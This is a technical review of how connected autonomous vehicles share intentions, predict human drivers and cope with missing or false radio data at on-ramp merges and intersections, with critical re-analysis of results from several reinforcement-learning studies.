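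A suitable test would not be hard to build in SUMO, where drivers already have routes that a researcher could withhold from the CAVs. The simulated drivers should signal about as often as real ones and start moving over at widely varying distances from the exit. The researcher could then apply Bouton and colleagues' comparison to destinations, testing one policy with no information about them, one with a belief and one with the true value. If the policy with no information did as well as the one with the true value, there would be little point in estimating destinations.

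## Sharing machine intentions and predicting human ones

Connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) can send each other their plans by radio, so they don't need to guess what other CAVs will do. They can't observe a human driver's plan, and the driver may not have one yet. A merging system can therefore collect intentions from CAVs and predict them only for human drivers.

### Four classes of cooperation

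The engineering standards body SAE International divides cooperation between vehicles into four classes in its standard J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (latest edition 2025). The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reprints SAE's mottos and everyday equivalents for the classes in *Cooperative Driving Automation Transportation Systems Management and Operations Strategies and Use Cases*. The last column below applies the classes to the opening merge.

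| Class | Motto | Everyday equivalent | In the opening merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, status sharing | "Here I am and what I see" | Brake lights | CAV 2 sends its position and speed |
| B, intent sharing | "This is what I plan to do" | Turn signal | CAV 2 sends that it will slow to 21 m/s |
| C, agreement seeking | "Let's do this together" | Hand signals | CAV 1 asks for a gap and CAV 2 accepts |
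| D, prescriptive | "I will do as directed" | An official assigning lanes | A roadside unit orders CAV 2 to open a gap |

In intent sharing, the sender carries out its plan regardless of how the receiver responds, and the receiver can ignore the message, as *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains. In agreement seeking, vehicles can propose plans for one another and reject them.

A human-driven car with a transmitter can take part in Class A, according to FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary based on J3216. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) excludes such a car from Class D because the device that receives the order doesn't control the car. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) notes that J3216 doesn't cover planning by such cars in Class C. The closest most drivers come to Class B, in which vehicles share their intentions, is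 using the turn signal, which many use late or not at all.

SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) also describes a merge in which roadside equipment directs the CAVs. But nobody can direct Driver B this way, and SAE cautions that J3216 does not imply that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

### What a shared plan is worth

Suppose CAV 2 is 100 m from the merge point at 25 m/s. If CAV 1 receives only this position and speed, it has to allow for CAV 2 accelerating, which at 2 m/s² would bring CAV 2 to the merge point in 3.5 s. If CAV 2 also sends a message that it will brake at 2 m/s² to 21 m/s and then hold that speed, it will arrive after 4.6 s. The message alone gives CAV 1 an extra second to merge ahead.

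*Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with real cars on a test track in Michigan. A car approached on the main road at 13.4 m/s while another waited to merge from a standstill. The approaching car sent its position and speed ten times a second. Once a second it also sent its intention, given as the ranges of speed and acceleration it would stay within for the next ten seconds. A computer in the waiting car warned its driver once it could no longer guarantee a clear merge ahead of the other car.

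When the approaching car held its speed, the warning came after 2.7 s with status messages alone and after 3.4 s with shared intentions. When the car slowed down, the times were 2.8 s and 5.0 s, respectively. A later warning is better because it gives the driver more time to merge first, and none of the merges that began before the warning led to a conflict. With status messages alone, the warning times hardly differed between the two cases because the car began at the same speed in both.

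A person was driving the approaching car when it slowed down, so in a sense a human-driven vehicle shared its intention. However, Wang and colleagues knew beforehand that the driver would slow down, and they had calculated the limits in the message from earlier runs of the same manoeuvre. On a real road, a message like this would contain a prediction based on what Driver B usually does, and the guarantee would no longer hold if Driver B did something else.

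How far ahead the shared intentions extend also affects when the warning comes. In a simulation of a real on-ramp that starts at a stop sign, the warning came after 3.1 s without shared intentions, 4.3 s with five-second intentions and 5.2 s with ten-second ones. When five-second intentions were sent ten times a second, the timing barely changed even if only 20% of the messages arrived, because each one that arrives remains useful for several seconds.

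*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) compares shared plans with predictions in a larger simulation. A vehicle trying to change lanes on a busy motorway has to predict whether the lane change will work before it asks the car blocking it to slow down by 2 m/s. If traffic develops differently than predicted, the vehicle has to give up the lane change.

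| Vehicles per km of lane | Successful, assuming constant speeds | Successful, with shared plans |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 57% | 85% |
| 25 | 41% | 79% |

These figures are for a road without obstacles, and a stationary vehicle in the right lane changed them little. The gains are large, but they reflect near-perfect information and may not represent the benefit of exchanging messages. To represent shared plans, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues calculated the trajectories of vehicles up to 500 m ahead with the same models that move the vehicles in the simulator. A car with no radio but an equally good model of other drivers would have made the same predictions. The gains would also have been smaller if the comparison had used a better predictor than constant speed.

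Failing to change lanes is a bigger problem on a ramp than on the motorway, where a vehicle can stay in its lane and try again. After a failed attempt, CAV 1 has less of its 100 m left in which to merge.

### Trajectories that CAVs send one another

*MAPPO-PIS* applies intent sharing to a merging area with both CAVs and human drivers. It closely follows Chen and colleagues' set-up, with the same five actions, the same reward weights and a similar safety supervisor that checks the most urgent CAV first. Each decision goes through these steps:

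1. The CAV's network chooses an action from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.
2. An intention generator runs this action through the car's steering and speed controllers for eight steps. The result is a trajectory that gives the car's position, speed and heading at each step.
3. The CAV sends the trajectory.
4. A safety module compares it with the trajectories of the vehicles around it. For CAVs it uses the ones they sent, and for human drivers it predicts them with the IDM and MOBIL.
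5. If two trajectories overlap, the module replaces the action by the same rule as Chen and colleagues' supervisor. It then generates a new trajectory for that car and checks the next one.

For CAVs that it has not checked yet, the module uses their shared trajectories, which include their new decisions. This is the main change from Chen and colleagues, whose supervisor assumed that such a CAV would repeat its last action.

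But it includes only that one decision. Suppose CAV 2 sends a constant-speed trajectory. If it makes decisions every 0.2 s, as in Chen and colleagues' simulator, it can start braking at 2 m/s² at the next step, and the trajectory it sent would be off by about 2 m at the end. The safety module can also replace the action after the CAV has sent its trajectory. The trajectory is therefore closer to a proposal than to a plan in the J3216 sense, which the sender would carry out regardless.

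The policy does not receive the trajectories either. Its inputs are still the neighbours' positions and speeds, so CAV 1's network can't learn to head for a gap that CAV 2 has announced but not yet started to open. Sharing them can only help the safety module check an action the network has already chosen.

*MAPPO-PIS* tests the system at two traffic densities, with human drivers who either all drive in the same style or are a random mix of aggressive, normal and timid drivers. The table compares the system with plain MAPPO, which has neither shared intentions nor the safety module. The paper defines the collision rate as the share of time steps with a collision.

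| CAVs / human drivers | Driving styles | Collision rate, with sharing and safety module | Collision rate, plain MAPPO | Average speed, with → plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 / 1–3 | Same | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25.7 → 25.1 m/s |
| 3–6 / 3–6 | Same | 0.01 | 0.03 | 21.6 → 23.6 m/s |
| 1–3 / 1–3 | Mixed | 0.01 | 0.02 | 24.7 → 24.9 m/s |
| 3–6 / 3–6 | Mixed | 0.04 | 0.09 | 21.3 → 23.8 m/s |

The definition is hard to reconcile with the numbers. If a crash ends the run, 30 test runs can contain at most 30 time steps with a collision. For these to make up 9% of all steps, the average run would have to last only 11 steps, or about two seconds. The rates look more like shares of 90 runs, 30 for each of the three random seeds used in training. In that case, the rates in the last row correspond to four and eight crashes, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

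Mixed driving styles made the dense merge more dangerous for both systems. The traffic itself was probably harder to handle, since the collision rate also tripled for plain MAPPO, which doesn't use fixed models of human drivers. Those models could still explain part of the other system's increase.

The improvement, whatever its true size, can't be credited to sharing, because no test separates the effect of the shared trajectories from that of the safety module. Chen and colleagues' system used a supervisor without shared trajectories and had no collisions in dense traffic. A test could isolate the effect of sharing by keeping the safety module but making it assume, as Chen and colleagues' supervisor did, that unchecked CAVs repeat their last action. Driving 2 m/s more slowly may also account for part of the improvement in dense traffic.

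### Both kinds of intention at an intersection

*SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving CAVs both one another's intentions and a learned prediction of what human drivers will do. It studies an intersection without traffic lights rather than a merge. Each of the intersection's four approaches has one lane for turning left and two for going straight. In the main test, 90 vehicles arrive, half of them CAVs, and the human drivers are split equally among hesitant, normal and aggressive.

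Merging resembles crossing an intersection in that vehicles from different streams need the same piece of road, one has to go first, and some can't send their plans. The time available is also similar, since a car at the target speed of 50 km/h covers the last 55 m before the stop line in about four seconds. But a CAV at the intersection only has to choose between Stop and Go, and it can wait at the line as long as necessary. CAV 1 has to choose a gap, match its speed, and then stay between two other cars instead of crossing their path and leaving. The way the system handles information could therefore carry over to merging much more easily than its policy or collision rates.

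Only the CAV at the front of each lane makes a decision, every 0.1 s.

1. **Each CAV builds its own graph of the traffic.** Roadside equipment observes the human-driven vehicles and broadcasts their positions and speeds, while the CAVs send their own. If an update is late or missing, the CAV keeps the last valid one, so two CAVs can have different data on the same car. The graph includes up to three vehicles per lane and links those whose routes cross. It also links the front car in a lane with the one behind it.
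2. **A recurrent network predicts the human drivers' intentions.** It uses up to three seconds of each driver's movements, including hesitations and hard accelerations. Its outputs are the probabilities that the driver will keep moving, will enter the conflict area within one second, and is aggressive. These go into the graph with three further numbers that summarise the driver's recent motion.
3. **The policy chooses Stop or Go.** It uses attention to weigh up the linked vehicles. All CAVs share the same network, but each applies it to its own graph.
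4. **The CAVs exchange their choices.** Each message contains only the sender's identity, Stop or Go, and the time.
5. **Each CAV settles conflicts for itself.** It ranks all the Go requests it has received, including its own, and accepts them in order unless one conflicts with a request it has already accepted. It also changes its own Go to Stop if a human-driven car is likely to occupy the same space at the same time. A further rule can release a car if everyone has been waiting too long.

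The ranking uses a priority score, which simplifies to

$$P = 0.4\,\bar w + 0.3\,\bar q + 0.2\,\frac{q}{q+q_c} + 0.1\,(1-\bar d),$$

where $\bar w$ is the waiting time, $q$ is the number of vehicles on the CAV's approach, $q_c$ is the largest number on any conflicting approach, and $\bar d$ is the distance to the stop line. A bar means that the value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Because each CAV calculates the ranking itself, two CAVs can both rank themselves first. Suppose CAV 1 and CAV 2 are at the stop line on conflicting routes. Their scaled waiting times are 0.5 and 0.3, and vehicle counts are divided by ten to scale them. CAV 1's approach has four vehicles. CAV 2's approach has six, but CAV 1 still counts five because it hasn't received the update about the vehicle that just joined.

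| Data used | CAV 1's score | CAV 2's score | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV 1's, with five vehicles behind CAV 2's stop line | 0.51 | 0.48 | CAV 1 |
| CAV 2's, with six | 0.50 | 0.52 | CAV 2 |

Both cars therefore keep their Go decisions. They recalculate 0.1 s later, and if the missing update has arrived by then, CAV 1 changes to Stop before it has moved more than a few centimetres. At 25 m/s on a motorway, each car would have travelled 2.5 m in that time.

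### The routes are given

A CAV receives data about every other vehicle, including human-driven ones. This data includes the vehicle's direction, either straight on or left, which Fan and colleagues call its "predefined movement direction". The policy receives the direction as an input, and the system uses the routes to work out which vehicles can collide. Even without this input, a CAV could tell the direction from the vehicle's lane, because each lane serves only one direction.

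A human driver's style and timing are therefore the only unknowns, as in the plain on-ramp tests. The system's predictions would help somewhat with Driver B, who may or may not make room, but the tests include no one like Driver A, who might leave at the next exit or stay on.

### What the messages and predictions contributed

The main test consisted of 45 episodes with 4,050 vehicles in total. The collision rate is the share of vehicles that collided, and crossing times include only the vehicles that got through.

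| System | Vehicles that got through | Vehicles in collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.53% | 0.10% | 35.3 s |
| Without CAV-intent exchange | 90.77% | 1.22% | 35.9 s |
| Earlier learned controller for mixed traffic | 92.56% | 0 | 52.9 s |
| Rules based on time to collision | 100% | 0.20% | 97.5 s |
| First come, first served | 92.30% | 1.17% | 58.2 s |
| MAPPO without the graph or intentions | 74.64% | 3.89% | 31.1 s |
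| Every CAV goes at once | 70.02% | 6.56% | 30.4 s |

A rate of 0.10% means that about four vehicles collided, probably in two crashes. That is too few to tell whether the full system is less safe than the earlier controller, which had no crashes, but the full system was much faster and left fewer vehicles stuck.

Without the exchange of intentions, about 49 vehicles collided, and the number that did not get through rose from roughly 100 to more than 370. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show that sharing intentions is better than predicting them, because removing the messages also removes most of the coordination between CAVs. Step 5 ranks a CAV's own request against those it has received, so if none arrive, it has nothing to rank its own against. A fairer comparison would let each CAV predict the other CAVs' choices from their movements, as it already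 does for human drivers.

To test the human-intent predictions separately, Fan and colleagues removed them in traffic where 65% of the human drivers were hesitant. The collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.34% of vehicles, and the average crossing time rose from 43.9 to 49.9 s. Every vehicle got through with or without the predictions.

Removing the exchange of intentions added 1.12 percentage points to the collision rate and removing the predictions added 0.25, but these increases are not directly comparable because the two tests used different traffic. The baselines also differed. With the full system, all vehicles got through in the hesitant traffic but took longer on average than in the main test. In addition, a CAV without predictions still checks whether human-driven cars are about to enter its path, whereas a CAV without messages has no similar check for other CAVs. To compare the two,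 the researchers would need to remove each one, and then both, in the same traffic.

The rise in collisions without predictions is also uncertain. If this test also had 45 episodes with 90 vehicles each, the rates correspond to about four and 14 vehicles, or two and seven crashes. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance almost one time in five. Stronger evidence that the predictions helped is that step 5 overruled 35% of the policy's choices with them and 50% without them. Some of this effect may come from the test itself, because Fan and colleagues do not describe retraining the policy without predictions, and a network that has learned to rely on certain inputs can do worse without them than one that never had them.

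### The aggressive drivers it misses

The predictor correctly classified 89.87% of 1,954 recorded driver histories as aggressive or non-aggressive, including 92.05% of the non-aggressive ones but only 66.47% of the aggressive ones.

These percentages are enough to work out the underlying counts.

| | Classified as aggressive | Classified as not aggressive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 111 | 56 | 167 |
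| Not aggressive | 142 | 1,645 | 1,787 |

Only 8.5% of the histories came from aggressive drivers, so labeling every driver "not aggressive" would have been right 91% of the time. When the predictor labeled a driver aggressive, it was wrong more often than right. These false alarms mostly cause delays. The 56 misses are more worrying, because the policy may choose Go in front of a driver who won't slow down.

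The prediction of whether a driver will enter the conflict area within a second is more useful to a CAV that is about to go. In a separate set of 820 short recordings, it caught 144 of 162 entries and missed one in nine. The final check on human-driven cars may catch some of the missed entries, but it considers only cars that have already entered, or that are close and moving or accelerating fast enough. It would have very little time to catch a driver who waits at the line and then suddenly goes.

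Fan and colleagues also tested sudden changes like this. They made 70% of the human drivers aggressive and, every 12 to 22 s, had one driver act unpredictably, such as by accelerating suddenly, braking hard, forcing a lane change or starting and then braking. Every vehicle still got through, but 8.42% were in collisions, compared with 0.10% in ordinary heavy traffic. If there were 90 vehicles per episode, seven or eight of them collided in each episode on average.

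The paper describes this as a reduced safety margin, which understates a rate 84 times as high. Aggressive drivers alone can't explain the increase, because the rate was 0.36% in a test with mostly aggressive drivers but lighter traffic and no sudden manoeuvres. Fan and colleagues suggest that an abrupt manoeuvre makes the prediction outdated after the CAV has acted on it. Some of the crashes may have involved only human drivers, since the rate covers all vehicles and one of the manoeuvres has a following car rush forward. The study does not separate these crashes from those involving a CAV.

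### Late and missing messages

To test the radio links, Fan and colleagues delayed the data on vehicles' positions and speeds by up to 180 ms, or discarded up to half of it. Crossing times rose by about one to two standard deviations, while the share of vehicles that got through and the collision rate stayed close to normal. They then delayed or discarded the exchanged intentions in the same way, with the position data already slightly impaired. Delays of up to 180 ms changed each result by no more than about a third of a standard deviation, and losing up to half the messages also had little effect.

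A change in the collision rate can be small in standard deviations but large relative to the rate itself. If two of the 45 episodes in the main test had a crash between two cars, the average collision rate was 0.10%, with a standard deviation between episodes of about 0.46 percentage points. An increase of a third of a standard deviation would then raise the rate to 0.25%, two and a half times as high. The results are good evidence that delays don't cause frequent crashes, but they can't rule out that delays make rare crashes twice as common.

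The impairments were also fairly mild. A car at the target speed travels 2.5 m in 180 ms. Each CAV at the front of its lane sends ten messages a second, so even if half of all messages are lost, independently of one another, the chance of losing ten in a row is only about one in a thousand. A lorry that blocks the signal for a second would be a much harder test, because CAV 1 would travel 25 m in that time on the opening ramp.

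## Missing, late and false observations

CAV 1 can detect that an expected message is missing, but a false message is harder to deal with because it looks like any other. Satellite positioning is one source of false data. In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), positioning errors alone produced ghost vehicles (detections of cars that don't exist) when a simulated CAV combined radio messages with its own sensor data. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) found that position estimates became less accurate as more vehicles sent data, because the extra messages also contained errors.

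A late message also contains an error, since at 25 m/s a position that is 0.4 s old is wrong by 10 m. But CAV 1 can correct most of this error if the message includes a timestamp, which is much easier than correcting an error of unknown size and direction. Even if CAV 1 assumes that the other car kept its speed when it was braking at 2 m/s², the corrected position is only 16 cm out. AL3IS performed fairly well with delays of one second, and Fan and colleagues found little harm from delays of up to 180 ms at their intersection.

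### How one wrong position affects other cars

*Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which several CAVs could all keep their speed and pass the merge point in turn. Vehicle 1 then receives a wrong position for vehicle 2 and slows down to yield. Vehicle 3 has correct data, but its policy has never learned what to do when another car brakes in this situation, because the other cars kept going during training. Its reaction is unpredictable and may lead to a delay or a collision, which checking vehicle 3's sensors would not prevent.

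The same thing happened in the simulations. In one run, vehicle 4 received data that showed vehicle 2 farther back and slower than it was. Vehicle 4 braked to avoid it, and vehicles 1 and 3 then braked as well. When the error was reversed, vehicle 4 appeared to have plenty of room and collided with vehicle 2 two steps later.

Shared data normally helps vehicles cooperate, but false data can mislead every vehicle that relies on it (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*).

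### Sensible plans that don't fit together

CAVs can also get in each other's way when their data is correct but not the same. Suppose CAV 1 and CAV 2 follow the same rule in the opening merge. If Driver B's probability of yielding is above 0.7, CAV 1 enters ahead of Driver B and CAV 2 keeps its speed. Otherwise, CAV 2 slows down and CAV 1 drops back into the gap behind Driver B.

CAV 2 is behind Driver B and has just detected brake lights, so it estimates a probability of 0.8. CAV 1 is further forward, where it can't see the brake lights, and estimates 0.6.

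| | CAV 2 keeps its speed | CAV 2 slows down |
|---|---|---|
| CAV 1 enters ahead of Driver B | Works if Driver B yields | CAV 2 opens a gap that nobody uses |
| CAV 1 drops back | CAV 1 heads for a gap that isn't opening | Works even if Driver B doesn't yield |

Each CAV picks the plan that looks better given its own information. CAV 1 therefore drops back while CAV 2 keeps its speed, and CAV 1 uses up part of its 100 m ramp looking for a gap that isn't there.

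Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, study this problem for cooperating robots. They point out that the robots need to choose the same plan but don't need to hold the same beliefs. In this example, estimates of 0.75 and 0.95 would both lead to the first plan, but 0.69 and 0.71 would lead to different plans.

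In this method, each robot first works out the best joint plan from its own data. It then checks whether the other robot would choose the same plan, whatever the other robot might have observed, and whether the other robot would expect it to choose that plan too. If the plan is the same in every case, the robots go ahead without exchanging messages. Otherwise they share data and repeat the check.

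For two robots, Kundu and colleagues prove that this always ends with both choosing the same plan. The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors, so it doesn't cover messages lost when the CAVs need to agree. Losses also matter most at that point at an intersection, where Fan and colleagues single out cases in which conflicting CAVs request access at the same time. Even without losses, two CAVs can agree on a dangerous merge if both have the same false position for Driver B.

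### Training against the most damaging error

Shi and colleagues' system, OFT-MARL, learns to handle false data by training against an adversary. Random errors are often too small to matter, or occur when they don't affect the merge, so a policy trained on them is exposed to few serious faults.

At each fault, the simulator randomly picks a vehicle and one of its neighbours, and the vehicle receives false data about that neighbour. The adversary is a neural network that receives all the vehicles' observations and chooses how far to shift the neighbour's reported position and speed, up to a fixed limit. Its reward is the negative of the vehicles' total reward, so it learns to choose the errors that reduce that total the most. The vehicles train at the same time and learn to cope with these errors.

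Each vehicle also has a recurrent network that tracks how its neighbours have been moving. For each neighbour, the network estimates the true position and speed, and the probability that the latest reading is false. The simulator provides the correct answers during training. The policy uses these estimates and the original reading to choose an acceleration.

The test has four vehicles on a single-lane main road and an on-ramp. Shi and colleagues compare the full system with a version that has no recurrent network and with plain MADDPG, the actor-critic method that both are based on. They trained each system six times with an adversary and tested the best resulting policy against several kinds of fault. The collision rates appear to be the share of test runs that had a collision.

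| Fault during the test | Full system | No recurrent network | Plain MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| Random errors | 10.4% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| Adversary trained with the full system | 6.8% | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Adversary trained with the version without a recurrent network | 8.7% | 13.2% | 15.9% |
| Adversary trained with plain MADDPG | 8.2% | 17.8% | 17.6% |
| New adversary trained against the finished policy | 10.1% | 15.2% | 21.6% |

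The full system had the lowest collision rate for every kind of fault, but random errors still made its collisions more than four times as common. Shi and colleagues claim that it performs nearly as well as a fault-free system, but they base this on averages over all six training runs. Averaged this way, its collision rate was 12.5% with faults, against 11.3% for plain MADDPG trained and tested without them. Even the fault-free rate was high because they deliberately made the merge difficult, with short headways and widely varying starting speeds.

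The averages also suggest that most of the improvement came from changes to the training. With faults, plain MADDPG had a collision rate of 22.9%. The version without a recurrent network lowered this to 15.1%, largely by giving the critics true observations while the actors received false ones. Adding the recurrent network lowered it by another 2.6 percentage points.

The most damaging error by this measure isn't necessarily the most dangerous. In a separate test of policies trained on random errors, switching to an adversary reduced plain MADDPG's collision rate from 21.2% to 18.4%, while the average run took about one step longer. The adversary is rewarded for delays as well as crashes, and unnecessary braking causes delays. A test of safety would need an adversary rewarded only for collisions.

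### Detecting and repairing false positions

Across 1,000 runs, the recurrent network detected 9,296 of 9,708 false readings (95.8%) and wrongly flagged 37 of 59,748 correct ones. It reduced the average speed error from 3.46 to 1.45 m/s and the average position error from 9.10 to 3.36 m, which is still most of a car's length.

These errors were probably easier to detect because they were large. The root mean square of the position errors was 9.3 m, barely above the average of 9.1 m, so most must have been close to that size. Random errors may have caused so many collisions partly because many of them would be smaller and therefore harder to detect.

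In two examples, vehicle 2's network detects a sudden error sooner than a gradual one. In the first, the position data for vehicle 3 suddenly jumps 6 m forward. The network detects this at once and estimates a position 0.8 m from the true one. In the second, the position error grows by 1 m per step and the speed error by 0.4 m/s per step. The network misses the fault at first and detects it three steps later, when the data is wrong by 4 m and 1.6 m/s. It then reduces these errors to 1.4 m and 0.36 m/s.

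The network can't correct every kind of observation error. Shi and colleagues allow errors only in a neighbouring vehicle's position and speed, so their test includes no ghost vehicles and no real vehicles missing from the data.

False readings were also unusually common, at 14% of the total. If the network kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on a road where one reading in 10,000 was false, nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be wrong.

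All four vehicles use the same policy and none is driven by a human, so the network has learned normal driving only from cars that make decisions in the same way. Driver B may hesitate, brake late or speed up to close a gap, and the test doesn't measure how often the network would mistake this for a fault. Nor does it measure whether a human in vehicle 3's place would stop an error from spreading or make it worse. Shi and colleagues suggest adding information about driving habits in future work, to help the system deal with different kinds of vehicle.

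### Training with noise in mixed traffic

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* (Lin, Nie and Hou, 2025) includes human-driven vehicles. Its method, CA-MAPPO, adds adversarial errors to the observations during MAPPO training and gradually strengthens them, so the policy learns basic driving before it has to cope with very unreliable data.

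Lin and colleagues report a success rate of over 70% on a multi-lane on-ramp merge and a top average speed of over 19 m/s. They tested their method without noise and with noise of varying strength, and say it performed significantly better than MAPPO and MAACKTR. If the success rate was just above 70%, nearly three in ten attempts failed, which is far too many for a real road.

### Which messages matter most

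*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for CAV Cooperative Merging Considering Communication Failure* (Fan and Chung, 2025) studies missing data rather than false data. Its SUMO simulation has five CAVs and five human-driven vehicles on a two-lane road with an on-ramp. The human-driven vehicles also send their positions and speeds, so a lost message can hide either Driver B or CAV 2.

They trained MAPPO under three conditions:

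- All messages arrive.
- The actors lose 20% of the messages about nearby vehicles and about traffic in their own lane.
- The actors lose the same messages, and the critic also loses 20% of the information about the CAVs.

Losing the actors' messages had a fairly small effect, but losing the critic's information as well made traffic clearly slower and less safe. Fan and Chung conclude that this global information is crucial.

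Because a critic is needed only during training, this result shows which information matters while the policy is learning, not which messages CAV 1 needs on the road. Researchers training in a simulator can avoid the problem by giving the critic complete data, as Shi and colleagues do.

Fan and Chung then increased the loss rate to 40%. If each message is lost independently, a CAV receives data on all six of its nearest neighbours less than 5% of the time. Collisions still changed relatively little. The main effects were lower average speeds and longer completion times, which they attribute to the large penalty for collisions in the reward. Their own system, AMAPPO, adds attention to MAPPO, and its speeds and completion times worsened less than those of plain MAPPO.

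Replacing missing data with zeros may have made the losses more harmful than necessary, because the system also uses zeros when there are fewer than six vehicles nearby. If Driver B's message is lost, CAV 1's policy receives the same input as if Driver B weren't there. Keeping the last valid reading, as Fan and colleagues do at their intersection, would avoid this.

### Adding information about each part of the road

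*Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) gives CAVs information about traffic beyond their nearest neighbours. A roadside unit collects data from all vehicles, including human-driven ones, and divides the road into a 150 m zone before the merge, a 100 m merging zone and a 100 m ramp. It sends the CAVs the average speed and traffic density in each zone, and the lengths of the queues on the main road and in the acceleration lane. Each CAV can change lane, set its acceleration or choose a gap of 5 to 20 m to the car ahead.

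The most useful comparison is with a system that also changes lanes and adjusts gaps but relies on local information. The collision rate is the share of CAVs that collide. A merge succeeds if a vehicle from the ramp enters the main road without colliding or stopping.

| Share of CAVs | Average speed, local → Z-Merge | Collision rate, local → Z-Merge | Successful merges, local → Z-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
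| 5% | 9.8 → 10.7 m/s | 6.3% → 6.3% | 17.5% → 16.5% |
| 20% | 12.2 → 16.4 m/s | 5.0% → 5.0% | 38.8% → 51.2% |
| 60% | 22.4 → 23.3 m/s | 6.2% → 2.7% | 82.6% → 93.3% |

With few CAVs, the extra information made almost no difference to merging, probably because too few vehicles could act on it. With 60% CAVs, it cut the collision rate by more than half. The paper's text gives different collision rates for the local system, 21.2% with 5% CAVs and 4.5% with 60%, which would make the gain at 60% somewhat smaller. The local system is also an earlier method, not *Z-Merge* without its zone data, so other design differences may have contributed to the gain.

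Zone averages should be less sensitive to individual errors. If one of ten cars reports a speed that is 5 m/s too high, the average is only 0.5 m/s too high. But CAV 1 can't determine from an average whether there is a car next to it. Ibork and colleagues report no test with deliberately lost or false data.

### When a driver breaks the pattern

Fault repair works because cars move smoothly. A car braking at 6 m/s² is 12 cm from its constant-speed path after 0.2 s, and takes 1.4 s to move 6 m from it. If a reading taken 0.2 s after the last one puts the car 6 m off that path, the data must be wrong. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026), which deals with sensor data in general, uses a similar limit on how fast a quantity can change.

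A gradual change is much more ambiguous. In Shi and colleagues' second example, vehicle 3's apparent speed rises by 0.4 m/s per step more than its true speed. A driver accelerating at 2 m/s² gains 0.4 m/s every 0.2 s, so Driver B could produce the same speed readings by accelerating to keep CAV 1 out. Comparing position with speed may help, since a real car's position has to change in line with its speed. But if a faulty sensor gets both wrong in a consistent way, its readings look exactly like those from a real manoeuvre. *Noise Robust Online Inference for Linear Dynamic Systems* (2015) describes the same problem in tracking moving targets, where no filter can easily determine at once whether a surprising reading comes from the target or the sensor.

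Fault repair could therefore suppress a real warning, though this is an inference that none of the merging studies here tests. In both of Shi and colleagues' examples, vehicle 3 only appears to be pushing ahead, so vehicle 2 should keep its speed and go first. If Driver B really is speeding up, the same response puts CAV 1 in Driver B's path. The policy still receives the original reading, so the warning doesn't disappear completely. But nearly all the readings the network flagged in testing were false, and if training was similar, the policy will have learned to give flagged readings little weight.

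Rejecting one reading can also lead a filter to reject later ones. Suppose a filter rejects the first reading that shows Driver B accelerating and continues to predict a constant speed. The next reading will be further from the prediction, so the filter may reject it too. After 1.5 s of acceleration at 2 m/s², Driver B is travelling 3 m/s faster and is more than 2 m closer than predicted. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) reduces this risk by increasing the uncertainty assigned to the filter's predictions after each rejection, so that the filter can return to the true path sooner.

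A second sensor would help separate the two cases. If CAV 1's radar and CAV 2's camera both show Driver B speeding up, a fault is unlikely. Researchers could test the danger directly by extending Shi and colleagues' simulation to include human drivers who suddenly change their minds. They would leave the data correct and count how often the network flags it as false and a collision follows.

At least one real car has used a check that delayed its response to danger: the Uber test car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in a crash that involved neither merging nor fault repair. According to the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's software was designed to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it verified the hazard.

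## Vehicles that change what human drivers do

The systems described so far try to predict what Driver B will do, or merge without knowing. CAVs can also change what Driver B does. If the car ahead of Driver B slows down, Driver B has to slow down too, and if CAV 1 edges towards the lane, Driver B has to respond somehow. Some researchers reward CAVs for helping other vehicles and let them learn how. Others plan in advance for one CAV to hold back the traffic behind it, or have a CAV make a small move to find out how a driver reacts.

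### Altruism as an angle

Social value orientation, a term from psychology, is how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. *RACE-SM* (2024), a study of on-ramp merging, describes it as the angle of a line on a graph, with the person's own reward on the horizontal axis and other people's on the vertical axis. At 0° only the person's own reward counts, and at 90° only other people's.

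*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* applies this to a CAV with angle $\phi$, whose total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{own}}\cos\phi + r_{\text{others}}\sin\phi .$$

Suppose yielding lowers CAV 2's own reward by one unit and raises other vehicles' reward by three. Yielding then changes CAV 2's total by $-\cos\phi + 3\sin\phi$, which is positive when $\tan\phi$ exceeds 1/3, or when $\phi$ exceeds about 18°. At 10° the change is −0.46, so CAV 2 keeps its speed. At 30° it is +0.63, so CAV 2 yields.

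| Angle | Gain to others needed for CAV 2 to give up 1 |
|---|---|
| 0° | No gain is enough |
| 10° | 5.7 |
| 18.4° | 3 |
| 45° | 1 |
| 71.6° | 0.33 |
| 90° | Any gain |

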